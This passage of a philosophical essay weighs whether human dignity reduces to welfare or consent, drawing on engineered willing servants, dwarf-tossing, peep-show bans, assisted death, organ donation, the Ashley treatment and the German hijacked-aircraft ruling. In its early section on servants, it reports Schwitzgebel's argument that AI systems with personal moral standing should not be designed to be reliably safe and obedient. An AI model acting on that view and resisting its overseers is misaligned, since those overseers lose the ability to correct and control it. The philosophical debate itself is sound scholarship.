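Given these assumptions, Bales argues that the content of the servants' desires impairs their autonomy. They want to vacuum because somebody wants a clean room, and to cook because somebody is hungry. Someone who always checks what another person wants before wanting anything is hardly governing herself. Bales compares the servants with a woman described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. Unlike the servants,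 she has other desires that she could recover. Bales also thinks that being created solely to serve impairs autonomy, whatever one's desires are. He says there are strong reasons against creating such beings, but not that it could never be justified.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think the fault is a lack of self-respect. They propose that anyone who creates beings with the moral standing of humans should give them a proper sense of their own value. Adams's animal fails to see that its life matters more than a pleasant dinner, and its breeders are to blame. They think a soldier may reasonably die for his comrades, but they would pity a commoner who killed himself to amuse a Roman emperor. They are less sure about Sun Probe, because a scientist might think such a mission worth dying for.

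In his 2025 paper, Schwitzgebel gives three arguments that self-respect is good in itself. He first imagines someone like the animal, changed only so that it recognises its own worth. He thinks the world is better for the change, though he admits that this won't persuade anyone who lacks the intuition. Second, he argues that since we should recognise everyone else's worth, it would be strange to make an exception for ourselves. He gives the example of someone who sees a train full of passengers in a mirror and respects them all, then stops respecting one on realising that it is himself. Finally, he notes that Kantians, Aristotelians and the major monotheistic religions already value self-respect. Classical utilitarians don't, and he accepts that a world full of delighted slaves would probably be good by their standards.

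The mirror argument is the strongest, but a willing servant might reply that she respects herself as much as anyone and prefers helping people. Schwitzgebel answers that self-respect includes a readiness to stand up for oneself. He describes Cam, who has cleaned the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle in the desert at weekends. Cam serves others without putting his interests below theirs, and he could leave if conditions became bad. A being whose makers ensured that it would never object to mistreatment lacks that readiness to stand up for itself. Schwitzgebel concludes that if AI systems ever have the moral standing of persons, nobody should design them to be reliably safe and obedient.

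A defender of the reduction would find it hard to dismiss the animal's consent as misinformed. They might argue that the animal underrates itself, so it is mistaken about something important and its consent isn't valid. But by the figures above, its remaining life contains less welfare than the dinner, and the animal knows that. It is mistaken only if its life has a worth that doesn't depend on how well it goes, which is what dignity was supposed to be.

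### Which causes spoil consent

The remaining repair is to count consent only if the desires behind it arose in the right way. Every desire has outside causes, including genes, parents, friends and advertisements. If outside causes always spoiled consent, nobody would ever have consented to anything. The condition must therefore separate the causes that spoil consent from those that don't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* calls this distinction "extremely elusive". Philosophers agree that brainwashing undermines autonomy but disagree about why.

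Deliberate influence is too broad a test, because parents deliberately shape what their children want. Bales doubts he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him.

Mele's test is narrower. On Bales's reading, desires implanted at creation are compelled if the person is practically unable to get rid of them. Human beings may start with some desires like this, such as the desire for food, but we also have many that we can give up or that we acquired later in better ways. Bales's servants have only the compelled kind. The test is fairly exact and does not refer to tools or dignity, but it is easy to satisfy. The breeders could give Adams's animal a mild interest in chess and a liking for opera that it might outgrow. Its mental life would begin to resemble ours, but it would still want to be eaten. Anyone who instead concluded that all agreements based on an unshakeable implanted desire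 were void would have to explain why a mother's agreement to give her child a kidney is valid, since her love may be as unshakeable as the animal's desire and may have been implanted by evolution.

Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest giving the being time to explore other values and possibly change its own. They contrast Sun Probe with Second Probe, which grows up with loving robot parents, goes to school and eventually chooses the same fatal mission for the same reasons. Second Probe's choice does seem more its own. But a skilled breeder might build an animal so that 999 out of every 1,000 still chose to be eaten at the restaurant after the best education available. If their agreement counts, the time to explore has protected very few of them. If it doesn't, the problem must be the breeder's purpose, since the animals have had the same opportunities as Second Probe.

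A defender could therefore focus on purpose, and say that nobody may rely on an agreement if he produced the desire behind it in order to get that agreement. This rule covers the dean and a restaurant that breeds its own animals. But it also covers a suitor who spends months trying to make a woman want to marry him, and if he succeeds, her acceptance is perfectly good. He can say that she was able to judge him and turn him down. A farmer who brings up his small daughter to love the farm, hoping she will take it over, can't say that, because he is helping to form the judgment she will use. But it counts in his favour that he wants her to have a good life of her own and would let her choose another career.

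Bales draws roughly this line. He holds that an outside influence is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for the person's agency, as when a maker directs that agency toward his own desires and so treats the person as a tool. He suspects that choosing a being's goals can be acceptable if its maker has its flourishing in mind and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish. This test distinguishes the farmer from the breeder better than the others do. But a maker who cares only that his servants are happy fails it, so the test cannot be restated as concern for their welfare. It is very close to Kant's formula of humanity, and anyone who adopts it to defend reducing dignity to welfare or consent has assumed that persons are not tools.

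Bales manages without the word "dignity" and calls what he defends autonomy, as Macklin could point out. The test also borrows only part of the older idea. Bales allows other reasons to outweigh his, and Schwitzgebel would set his own policy aside if that were the only way to save humanity, so neither relies on a worth that nothing can outweigh. But autonomy in Bales's sense is no more exact than dignity, since people who agree that persons are not tools can still disagree about the farmer. A legislator who wanted exactness could list the forbidden methods, such as hypnosis and breeding for a wish to die, but the list would not cover a method nobody had thought of.

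Requiring desires to have the right history also causes a problem for servants who already exist. If the launderer's desires have the wrong history, her agreement is void, and under the consent principle everyone who gives her laundry to do wrongs her. Petersen thinks that if people gave up wearing clothes, we would owe her some clothes dirtied just so she could wash them, and it would certainly be unkind to lock her out of the laundry. Bales avoids this problem by asking only whether we may create such beings. A ban on making people for use would stop the breeder and let the launderer keep doing work she enjoys. But the ban would not be a condition on consent, because when the breeder acts, nobody yet exists who could consent or refuse.

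## Degrading or deadly acts that people agree to

Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, was living alone and out of work before he joined a company called Fun Production in July 1991. In its discotheque shows, he wore padding modelled on American football kit and customers threw him onto an air bed. The job paid 20,000 francs a month, and he said it gave him the first real ambitions of his life.

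That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show at a local club, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence soon banned another. Wackenheim and the company challenged both bans and won at first. One tribunal held that a mayor could not ban a show as degrading without special local circumstances, and the other found no affront to dignity. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled for the town's mayor, and it reversed the other decision the same day. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors may protect. It found that the show undermined dignity because it used a disabled person as a missile and presented him as disabled. The mayor could ban it even though Wackenheim took part willingly, for pay and with safety equipment.

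Patrick Frydman, the independent adviser who gave the court his opinion on the case, argued the point more fully in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (1995). He dismissed the danger of injury because the French record for a throw was 3.30 metres. He objected that customers, many of them drunk, picked a man up by a handle like a suitcase, and that the advertising traded on the man's disability. He thought a human cannonball at the circus was different. Wackenheim had agreed to be thrown, but Frydman answered that a victim's consent does not make violence lawful either. He thought the payment made it worse, because dignity should not be for sale.

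Frydman also thought it shocking to put one man's gain before the humiliation of a whole community. A national association of people of short stature had condemned the shows, as had Mimie Mathy, a well-known actress with dwarfism. Stirn (2024), in *Le principe de dignité de la personne humaine et ses incidences*, likewise stresses that the show mocked a group of people for their physical characteristics. He also quotes a standard commentary on the ruling, which says that nobody can consent to their own degradation. The objection that the show degraded Wackenheim is separate from the objection that it humiliated others with dwarfism. Any wrong to him would not depend on whether anyone else had dwarfism, and his consent could not excuse a wrong to others because he could not consent on their behalf.

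Critics of dignity can accept the objection about other people. Suppose the shows encouraged drunks to grab strangers with dwarfism in the street. Under the welfare principle, that harm would count against the shows, and it might easily exceed the value of Wackenheim's job and the customers' fun. But if the audience were large enough, its enjoyment would outweigh the harm, and the principle would permit the shows. The joint principle would permit them too, unless mocking a group counts as doing something to each of its members, in which case anyone a comedian offended could veto the act. So the reduction may lose a protection here, but only one for people other than the performers.

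Wackenheim thought the ban itself had injured his dignity, and he took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee. *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) records his argument that there was no work for dwarves in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". His lawyer asked whether courts were now to rule on citizens' happiness. The committee found for France, but it considered only his claim of discrimination, which it rejected because people without dwarfism could not be thrown. It accepted that protecting public order could involve considerations of dignity, but did not decide whether Wackenheim or the mayor understood dignity better. Frydman had already admitted that the complaint was morally embarrassing. The interior minister who urged mayors to ban the shows also ran the police, which would not hire anyone below a minimum height.

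In *Three Concepts of Dignity in Constitutional Law*, the American legal scholar Neomi Rao (2011) explains how both sides could appeal to dignity. She distinguishes the worth that everyone has from birth, which sets no standard for how to live, from a dignity that depends on living up to the community's ideals. People can lose this second kind, and a state may force them to keep it. Rao discusses the French ban and bans on the full veil under the heading of dignity as coercion.

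Her distinction makes it hard to defend the ban for Wackenheim's own sake. He could not lose his worth, so the customers could only fail to respect it. It is doubtful that Kant's formula supports even that charge, because Wackenheim, like the plumber, took part willingly and for ends of his own. The ban restricted him and took away a job he valued.

Frydman saw that mayors might use the ruling to justify censorship. In 1924 the Conseil d'État had let a mayor ban a boxing match as contrary to "moral hygiene". Frydman also noted that a century earlier, erotic shows had shocked people more than fairground exhibits of human oddities had. He wanted courts to apply the concept of dignity narrowly, and he did not think that erotic or pornographic shows would violate it. French courts have mostly followed his advice. Stirn mentions that when seaside mayors banned burkinis in 2016, the Conseil d'État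 decided the case without relying on dignity.

### The peep show

In 1981 Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that the authorities could not license peep shows, in which customers put in a coin and looked at a naked woman from closed cabins. It rejected the objection that the women were willing, reasoning that dignity is an objective value and that no individual can validly waive respect for it (quoted in Harrer and Valentiner, *Würde, Freiheit, Gleichheit*, 2024).

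According to Grupp and Stelkens (2026) in *Peepshow (Lösungsvorschlag)*, a model answer for law students, the court found the peep show degrading because the customer operates it like a vending machine and the woman cannot see who is watching her. In their account, it differs from striptease, which is at least a kind of dance; from prostitution, where the woman chooses her clients and so remains someone who acts; and from pornographic film, which puts a medium between the woman and the viewer.

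This reasoning is more precise than critics of dignity usually acknowledge, but its effect is odd. A woman who preferred the peep show because nobody there could touch her would have to give it up, yet she could legally take more dangerous work because it was considered less degrading. And if the problem is that she cannot see the customers or turn them away, an inspector could require a window to see them through and a switch to shut them out.

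Grupp and Stelkens add that the ban may serve less to protect the performers from themselves than to keep all women from being seen as objects for sale. This repeats the French argument about other people, and the same reply applies. Grupp and Stelkens call the peep-show rulings heavily disputed and say a student could defend the opposite answer.

German law has since moved towards the performers' position. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a criminal ban on organised help with suicide, describing dignity as the basis of a person's self-determination, not its limit. Harrer and Valentiner infer that sex work is compatible with dignity as long as those who do it keep the right to decide about themselves by their own standards. They also stress how much people's ability to use that right depends on money, status and the other work available. Their view is close to the consent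 principle, but with stricter conditions for valid consent, and it suggests that the 1981 rule restricted the performers more than it protected them.

### Pain and killing by agreement

Courts have also overridden consent without relying on dignity. In *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of a group of men who had met in private for years to inflict pain on one another for sexual pleasure. All of them were willing and none had needed medical treatment. The police found out only because they came across video recordings. The judges voted three to two to uphold convictions for assault causing actual bodily harm and, for three of the men, wounding.

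Lancaster University's *How the law enables the use of the so-called 'rough sex defence'* summarises the rule that nobody can consent to actual bodily harm or worse unless the activity falls under a recognised exception, such as tattooing or boxing. Lord Templeman spoke of the "degradation of victims", but the majority relied on the public interest, the risk of serious injury and infection, and the danger that the group would draw in young men. Lord Templeman wanted society to protect itself against a "cult of violence". Lord Mustill, who dissented, did not think the criminal law of violence should apply to private sexual acts of this kind.

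The exception for boxing makes the majority's position hard to defend. Boxers try to knock each other unconscious, and some suffer lasting brain damage, which none of these men did. A judge who cared only about welfare would have more reason to ban boxing than to ban what these men did. The consent principle permits their acts, and the welfare principle probably does too if they enjoyed them and the risks were small. The ruling restricted the men for very little benefit to anyone, and it would be unfair to blame the ruling on dignity.

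Killing someone who consents is a harder case. In March 2001 Armin Meiwes, of Rotenburg in Germany, killed and partly ate Bernd Brandes, who had answered his internet advertisement for a man willing to be eaten. A court in Kassel convicted Meiwes of manslaughter in 2004, but the Federal Court of Justice ordered a retrial. In 2006 a court in Frankfurt convicted him of murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment. German law has a much milder offence of killing someone at his own earnest request, but the courts held that it applies only if the request is what led the killer to act. Meiwes had killed for his own sexual satisfaction, which is one of the motives that make a killing murder under German law, so the verdict depended on his motive rather than on Brandes's dignity.

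A defender of the joint principle can condemn what Meiwes did. Brandes had taken alcohol and sleeping pills, and by the end he had lost so much blood that he could no longer have changed his mind. He was also forty-three, with a job and a partner, and probably had much to live for. But suppose a competent man with no family and only a few painful months left asks a stranger to kill him painlessly and eat him, and confirms his wish at the last moment. The stranger enjoys the meal and nobody finds out. Both principles permit this killing, as they did with Adams's animal, even though nobody engineered the man's desire.

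Most people would still think the stranger acted wrongly, even if they would let a doctor give the same man the same drug. A Kantian cannot explain this by saying that the man did not share the stranger's purpose, because he did. The difference is that the doctor kills the man for the man's own sake, while the stranger would have been just as pleased to kill someone with forty good years ahead of him. Neither principle accounts for that difference. This seems a real loss, although a critic can fairly ask what the dying man gains from a rule that denies him what he wants.

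### Selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill believed that the state should not interfere with adults for their own good, but he made an exception for slavery. In *On Liberty* (1859), he defended English law's refusal to enforce a contract in which someone sold himself as a slave. He wrote that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Mill argued that we let people dispose of their own lives because we value their freedom, but a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it.

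If this argument works, a believer in consent can refuse to enforce slavery without mentioning dignity. But the argument rules out too much. Someone who dies also gives up all future choices, so it would forbid assisted death, and probably entering an experience machine for life if the machine plays a fixed programme. It also treats a person's freedom as something to be preserved against that person's wishes, much as Kant treated a person's humanity.

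A simpler argument is that consent has to continue. Suppose a man sells himself for £50,000 to pay for his daughter's operation, and a year later he wants to leave. If what others do to him today requires his agreement today, anyone who holds him wrongs him, whatever he signed. The buyer may have a claim to the money, but he has no right to keep the man. This supports Mill's conclusion using only the consent principle. It also distinguishes slavery from death, because a dead man cannot later withdraw his consent.

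People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves. An alcoholic who asks his wife to stop him drinking wants her to do it when he objects. A soldier cannot resign in the middle of a battle. Mill thought that hardly any promises, except those about money, should be wholly irrevocable, which leaves room for promises that bind for a while. But then someone has to decide how much of their life a person can sign away. If the law enforces a two-year contract to serve but not a forty-year one, consent cannot explain the difference, because people agreed to both.

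The man might also never want to leave. As long as he is free to leave, he is legally a servant and not a slave, and the consent principle lets his master order him about without pay until he dies. A defender of dignity may call this degrading, but banning it to protect the man's standing would force him out of a house where he wants to stay. The consent principle can keep the protection that matters most to slaves, which is the right to leave.

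### Trading oneself for relief

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer asks her doctor for a lethal drug. She is competent and well informed, nobody is pressing her, no treatment would relieve her, and her family accepts her decision. The consent principle permits the doctor to help, and so does the welfare principle, since her remaining life contains more suffering than anything else. The joint principle therefore permits it too.

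The philosopher J. David Velleman denied that this settles the matter. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), he started from the premise that what is good for a person matters only because the person matters. Any benefit to the woman therefore matters only because she does, and it makes no sense to sacrifice her for it. Velleman added that her worth is a value in her, not a value for her, so it isn't hers to trade away. He allowed that death may be justified when someone can no longer keep both life and dignity.

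McMahan, whose own ethics centres on a constraint on killing, rejects Velleman's charge that people who kill themselves to escape suffering use themselves as instruments (*Human Dignity, Suicide, and Assisting Others to Die*, 2017). Someone who pushes a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to shield five other people needs the bystander to be there. A woman who ends her life to escape suffering from cancer doesn't use herself in this way, and would gladly get rid of the cancer instead if she could. Nor does she treat herself as a mere means, because she ends her life for her own sake.

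McMahan then restates the argument without referring to using people. On this version, rational nature ranks so far above well-being that nobody may destroy it, however much harm that would prevent. He finds the implications absurd. It would be wrong for a soldier to throw himself on a grenade that would otherwise tear off his comrades' limbs without killing them, or for anyone to kill an attacker who was about to paralyse a crowd. Doctors would have to save one life rather than prevent hundreds of people from becoming quadriplegic. Driving to the shop for ice cream would also be wrong, since it risks a life for a small pleasure.

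Velleman can answer some of these objections. A ban on destroying a person in exchange for benefits to her does not require keeping everyone alive for as long as possible, so it need not forbid the drive or determine how doctors should divide their resources. The ban also doesn't cover the soldier, because he does not trade himself for a benefit of his own. The attacker is a harder case, because he keeps his dignity and the people who kill him protect only their ability to walk.

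McMahan's point about painkillers is the hardest to answer. He argued in an earlier book that the same reasoning would forbid a patient to relieve her pain with a drug that dulled her mind. Doctors sometimes keep dying patients sedated until death. If a patient may accept that, she may permanently give up her ability to reason in exchange for relief, and Velleman has to explain why she may not also give up the few unconscious days that remain.

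Friderik Klampfer, in *Suicide, Euthanasia and Human Dignity* (2001), also held that killing a terminally ill patient to end her suffering can be consistent with respect for her dignity. The new child was supposed to make up for the loss of the man in the cottage, but nobody thinks the absence of pain makes up for the loss of the woman with cancer. Her family will lose someone irreplaceable whether she dies this week or next month.

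In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), Velleman made the stronger argument that a new option can harm people who never take it. Once patients may choose to die, those who go on living may have to justify it to the relatives who pay for their care. The need to protect patients from this could support a ban even if some of them would be better off dead. But the argument concerns pressure and its effects, so a defender of welfare or consent can use it too. Without this argument, forbidding the woman's request is a restriction on her.

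### Taking vital organs from willing donors

The dead donor rule forbids surgeons to kill a donor by removing organs. Some people who need transplants die because of this rule, since some organs deteriorate too much to use while doctors withdraw life support and wait for the donor's heart to stop. In 2012, Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu proposed that patients about to die after withdrawal of life support could choose to have surgeons remove their organs under anaesthetic, which would kill them. Suppose such a patient has one unit of welfare left and each person saved by a transplant would have 30. Waiting would save two people, for a total of 61 units, while operating at once would save five, for a total of 150. If the patient consents, the joint principle requires surgeons to operate at once.

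Adam Omelianchuk defended the dead donor rule in *The Inviolateness of Life and Equal Protection* (2022). He argued that killing donors for their organs treats the organs as worth more than the people who have them. In his view, human equality rests on a dignity that everyone has by having a rational nature, and this dignity does not come in degrees. If surgeons may kill only patients whose lives are going badly enough, a person's protection depends on her quality of life, which does come in degrees.

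Omelianchuk's argument creates a difficulty for defenders of consent. A healthy man of thirty might offer his heart, lungs, liver and kidneys to save five strangers. If he has 40 units of welfare ahead of him and they would have 150 between them, killing him passes both the consent test and the welfare test, and a surgeon who sends him home fails the welfare test. To turn him away, defenders of consent have to add a rule about who may volunteer. If only dying people may volunteer, Omelianchuk will say that the rule ranks lives.

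A defender can reply that such a rule ranks losses, not people. Watt's distinction between the value of a life and the importance of the person living it allows for this. A surgeon can accept that a dying patient gives up a few unconscious hours without thinking that the patient matters less than anyone else. This reply is good for patients at the very end of life, but it weakens as eligibility widens to people who are disabled or depressed and might have years left. They may reasonably suspect that doctors would accept their offer but refuse the same offer from others.

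A rule that nobody may kill a person except for that person's own sake would forbid a stranger from killing a consenting person for food, but would let a doctor help a woman with cancer die. It would also stop a surgeon from killing a healthy volunteer for organs, a result most people would welcome. But it would stop the surgeon from taking organs from a dying patient while she is still alive, even though she may want more than anything for her death to be of use to someone. Three people whom those organs could have saved would die because the surgeon had to wait.

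## People who cannot consent, and consent presumed for them

Infants and people in a coma or the last stage of dementia can neither agree nor refuse. Taken literally, the consent principle therefore makes it wrong to do anything to them, including vaccinating a baby or changing his nappy. It might even permit a father to let his baby starve, because a father who walks away does nothing to the baby.

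Because a baby cannot consent, people who believe in consent let a parent or a judge consent on his behalf, or ask what he would agree to if he could. If neither gives an answer, they do what is best for him.

### Wrongs that the victim never discovers

Consent works well for people who are only temporarily unable to give it. Suppose an orderly sexually assaults a woman while she is under anaesthetic for a knee operation. He does not injure her, and neither she nor anyone else ever finds out. According to hedonism, she has lost nothing. If the orderly enjoyed himself and feels no guilt, the assault raised total welfare, and the welfare principle permits it unless he could have done something else that raised welfare more.

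Other theories of welfare can count the assault as a harm to her. First Things' *Standing Against the Human "Dignity Deniers"* discusses a book by Charles Foster, who explains dignity in terms of thriving. On his view, a patient's life is better for her if its story is good, even if she cannot know how it goes. Medical students would therefore offend her dignity by practising intimate examinations on her while she was unconscious. An English appeal judge, Lord Justice Hoffmann, reasoned similarly about Tony Bland, a young man who had permanently lost consciousness. *Raqeeb, Haastrup and Evans* reports that Hoffmann thought it a fallacy that people have interests only in what they can experience, though it adds that this account of welfare is contestable. Even if he was right, the harm to one patient is only part of the total welfare at stake, and twenty students who learn to recognise a tumour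 may prevent far more harm than they cause.

The consent principle forbids both the assault and the examinations, however many future patients would benefit. It forbids them for the right reason, that nobody asked her. A hospital that wants its students to practise can ask patients beforehand and leave alone those who say no.

Now suppose the same woman arrives unconscious after a car crash, bleeding internally. She has not agreed to surgery any more than she agreed to the orderly's assault. To distinguish the two, we have to ask what she would have said, and she would clearly have agreed only to the surgery. Presumed consent of this kind is an estimate of a real person's wishes, and evidence can correct it. If the surgeon finds a card in her purse refusing blood transfusions, he has to reconsider what she would accept.

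### Consent given by someone else

We can estimate what the woman would choose because she has had wishes. A baby has never had any view about surgery, and imagining his answer tells us little, because a baby who could understand the question would be so unlike him. The law therefore usually lets parents consent for their children. But the parents at Willowbrook signed for the hepatitis experiments, so a parent's signature can't be enough.

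English courts limit consent given on a child's behalf by asking what is in the child's best interests. They apply the same test to adults who lack capacity. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* quotes Lady Hale's explanation that the court cannot consent to a treatment on a patient's behalf if it is not in his best interests. The judge therefore decides first what is best for the patient, and the court's consent only formalizes that judgment about welfare.

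*Dignity as recognition respect* gives more weight to the absence of consent. It discusses Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three infants with devastating brain damage whose doctors obtained permission from English courts to withdraw life support against their parents' wishes. The infants were probably not conscious, but the doctors could not rule out pain. The paper argues that nobody may impose a risk of serious pain on a child for a minimal benefit, because such a burden requires the consent of the person who will bear it. Parents therefore may not volunteer a child for a gruelling experimental treatment with almost no chance of success, though an adult may volunteer for one.

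This protection is useful and adds something to welfare, because it explains why parents have less authority over a child's body than the child will one day have. Someone must still weigh burdens against benefits, or it would forbid vaccination. It also protects a child only from burdens, so it doesn't settle what doctors may do to a child who will not suffer from it.

### The Ashley treatment

In 2004 doctors in Seattle began treating a six-year-old girl, known publicly as Ashley, to stop her growing. *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability* (Gunther and Diekema, 2006) describes her as never having developed beyond infancy. She could not sit up, walk or speak, and she was fed through a tube, but she smiled and made sounds when people showed her affection. Her specialists expected no significant improvement. When she showed early signs of puberty, her parents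 began to fear that she would grow too heavy for them to care for at home.

With the approval of the hospital's ethics committee, surgeons removed her uterus and breast buds. She then received high doses of oestrogen through skin patches, which closed the growth plates in her bones. Gunther and Diekema guessed that similar treatment might leave a boy who started at age five as much as 60 centimetres shorter and more than 45 kilograms lighter than he would otherwise have been.

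The doctors justified the treatment by its benefits to Ashley's welfare. They argued that her family could lift a smaller girl more often, hold her without a hoist and take her on outings, and might be able to keep her at home for longer. The main medical danger was blood clots, which they thought an acceptable risk. They also considered whether being small would lead people to treat her as a child when she was a woman. They thought this was unlikely to harm someone whose mind would always be a young child's, and that it might even help, since people would treat her in ways that suited her. *Disability*, which defends defining disability by its effect on wellbeing, argues that if the claims about Ashley's wellbeing were correct, the treatment enhanced her rather than disabled her.

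Gunther and Diekema's standard is stricter than the welfare principle and does not follow from it. Their standard allows doctors to alter a dependent person's body only for her own good. They condemned the forced sterilisations of the early twentieth century because doctors performed them for the supposed good of society, not of the patient. The welfare principle considers only total welfare, so it would have favoured stopping Ashley's growth if this had reduced her welfare by 5 units and spared her parents exhaustion worth 10 units.

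Bhavsar's *Respecting Human Dignity* (2012) quotes a statement by disability advocates that called the treatment an affront to Ashley's dignity and said that society should help everyone to reach their full human potential. Diekema and a colleague, Norman Fost, answered that objections of this kind were bare assertions. Bhavsar agrees, and points out that supporters also appealed to dignity, arguing that the treatment let Ashley live among her family. The Los Angeles Times' *Parents defend decision to keep disabled girl small* remarked that the one thing everybody seemed to agree on was that the case was about Ashley's dignity. Diekema and Fost's criticism is fair, because it is hard to say what human potential a girl who will never stand up would fulfil by being taller.

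Singer defended the treatment in a 2007 newspaper article and replied to the objection that dignity did not apply to Ashley at all. Kittay and Kittay report in *Whose Convenience?* that he argued we find babies cute but not dignified, and we do not attribute dignity to dogs and cats, although they operate at a higher mental level than infants. He concluded that we have no reason to attribute it to an older human being with an infant's mind.

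Part of this argument repeats Pinker's mistake about small cars, since a baby's moral worth doesn't depend on a dignified bearing. The comparison with animals is more serious. If dignity depends on rational nature, as Kant held, then Ashley seems not to have it, and Kant's theory protects her no better than the consent principle does. If dignity depends on being human, we need an explanation of why being human matters. The philosopher Eva Kittay and her husband Jeffrey, whose daughter Sesha has disabilities like Ashley's, reply that we don't give people intelligence tests before granting them human rights, and that every individual has intrinsic worth. They don't say where this worth comes from, but they suggest that Singer is wrong about animals, and that a circus elephant in a tutu makes us uneasy because it has a dignity too.

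Kittay made a better argument in a letter, published in IJFAB's *No More Ashley Treatments*, about a later article by Singer. She suspected that people accepted the treatment only for patients who "will never know the difference anyway", and she asked what else that would justify. The same reasoning could justify the way state institutions such as Willowbrook used to march residents naked to the showers and hose them down. It could also justify a family keeping a disabled daughter close by putting her in a cage and wheeling it from room to room.

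A welfarist can object that the hosing was cold and frightening and that a cage would be miserable, as was surely true at Willowbrook. But suppose the water is warm, the cage is padded, and the daughter smiles in both. If no other arrangement would make her or her family happier, the welfare principle gives no grounds for objection, and a parent acting in her best interests can consent on her behalf. Most people would still object strongly, including many who would allow the treatment Ashley had.

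The treatment itself is harder to judge. Kittay doubts that anyone knew enough about Ashley's inner life. Kittay's daughter Sesha has moved on from children's songs to Beethoven, and she and her housemates have grieved when told of a death. In *Ashley Revisited*, Diekema concedes that assessments of such patients rely heavily on what they can express. He reports that Ashley is now 28 and living at home, and that her parents say she is thriving and are glad they can still carry her. At least several hundred other children have probably had the treatment, but the controversy drove the practice underground, so nobody has studied the results properly. If the doctors were right about what Ashley could notice and how her family would care for her, it is difficult to see how a ban would have helped her.

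### Standing among other people

The philosopher Linda Barclay thinks that cases like the padded cage involve a kind of dignity that has little to do with autonomy. In *A case for dignity* (2018), she imagines Mary, who has advanced dementia and hates wearing clothes. Her carers give up trying to dress her and let her wander round the nursing home in a nappy. She also imagines Steve, a young man with profound cognitive impairments who loves to feed himself and makes a great mess. His family puts newspaper on the floor and sets down a bowl for him. Barclay says that Mary and Steve are not treated with dignity, even though they are content and the people looking after them are kind.

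Presumed consent may help Mary, who before she became ill probably had firm views about going naked in public, but it can't help Steve, who has been impaired since birth. Suppose that he would enjoy his food just as much at a low table with a plastic sheet under it, and that cleaning up would be no more trouble. The welfare principle then gives no reason to prefer the table to the floor, and his family's consent covers both, but most people would still tell the family to buy a table.

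Barclay explains this by saying that dignity is equal social standing, which we give one another through ordinary manners, such as thanking shopkeepers and apologising for being late. A carer can do the same by closing the door while helping someone to shower, even if that person no longer cares about privacy. A carer who talks to an old woman in a sing-song voice tells everyone within earshot that she is no more than a child. If Barclay is right, Gunther and Diekema were too quick to dismiss the worry that people would treat Ashley as a child, because they asked only whether it would harm her.

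It is not always clear what equal standing requires. We don't normally dress our equals by force, so clothing Mary against her will may lower her standing as much as leaving her undressed would. Barclay accepts that Mary might suffer real anguish and that dignity doesn't always come first. Barclay also warns that carers are more likely to abuse people they regard as inferior. A welfarist can share this concern, but it does not apply to Steve's affectionate family.

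Dignity in Barclay's sense is therefore not the untradeable worth that Kant described. BioEdge's *'Human dignity' is not 'useless'* reports that she agrees with Macklin about intrinsic dignity and defends only the social kind. But she must then explain why Steve's standing matters when he neither notices it nor suffers from losing it. She writes that good habits of care would make it natural to see dependent people as counting as much as anyone else. If Steve already counts that much, whatever other people see, then he has the intrinsic worth that Barclay gave up. If he doesn't, it is unclear why his family should treat him as though he does.

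### Passengers on a hijacked aircraft

Presumed consent can also go wrong for competent adults when there is no time to ask them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft as a last resort, if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared it void.

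One ground was that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief. The court could have decided the case on that ground alone, but it also held that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their dignity. It reasoned that the passengers are already helpless in the hijackers' hands, and that the state would treat them as "mere objects" by deciding on its own whether they live and killing them to save others. An aircraft carrying only hijackers is different because they can turn back at any time, so the state that shoots them down is holding them responsible for their own choice.

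The law's defenders said that passengers who board a plane consent to the risk of being shot down. The court called that "an entirely preposterous fiction", and it was right, since buying a ticket does not mean agreeing to be shot down. Defenders also said that the passengers were already doomed. The court answered that a person's dignity does not depend on how long she has left to live, and that nobody on the ground could be sure she was doomed. It accepted that the state must protect the people in the target area, but only by means that the constitution allows.

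Suppose it is certain that a hundred passengers have ten minutes to live and that their aircraft is heading for a tower with 2,000 people inside. The welfare principle requires the minister to order the aircraft shot down, but the consent principle, taken literally, forbids it.

The court's claim that the passengers are used as a means is doubtful. Their presence does nothing to help the rescue, and the pilot shooting the aircraft down would much rather the seats were empty. They are unlike McMahan's bystander, whose body was needed to stop the trolley. *Hijacked Airplanes* makes the more damaging criticism that the state also owes protection to the people in the tower. It argues that a private person who shot the aircraft down would commit a wrong, though an excusable one, but that the state faces a conflict between those people's right to be protected and the passengers' right not to be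 attacked. Because appeals to rights cannot settle this conflict, the article concludes, the state may save the greater number.

The court can reply that the duty not to kill comes before the duty to rescue, which is why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy man to save five patients. But it seemed permissible to divert McMahan's runaway train onto Young, who had decades left to live, while the passengers would lose only ten minutes of life. If the facts were certain, the court's absolute rule would let 2,000 people die for very little, and it would be hard to call giving up the rule a loss.

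Alexy (2015), in *Menschenwürde und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, contrasts the absolute conception of dignity, which rules out all balancing, with a relative one that allows it. A court that took the relative view could have treated the ten minutes differently from a whole life. Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006) defends the ruling differently, arguing that a statute would normalize something that should never be normal, and that an official who gives the order should have to face her own conscience and the consequences. This argument is a reason not to pass the law, but she might still be right to shoot under it. The court left open how criminal law should treat her.

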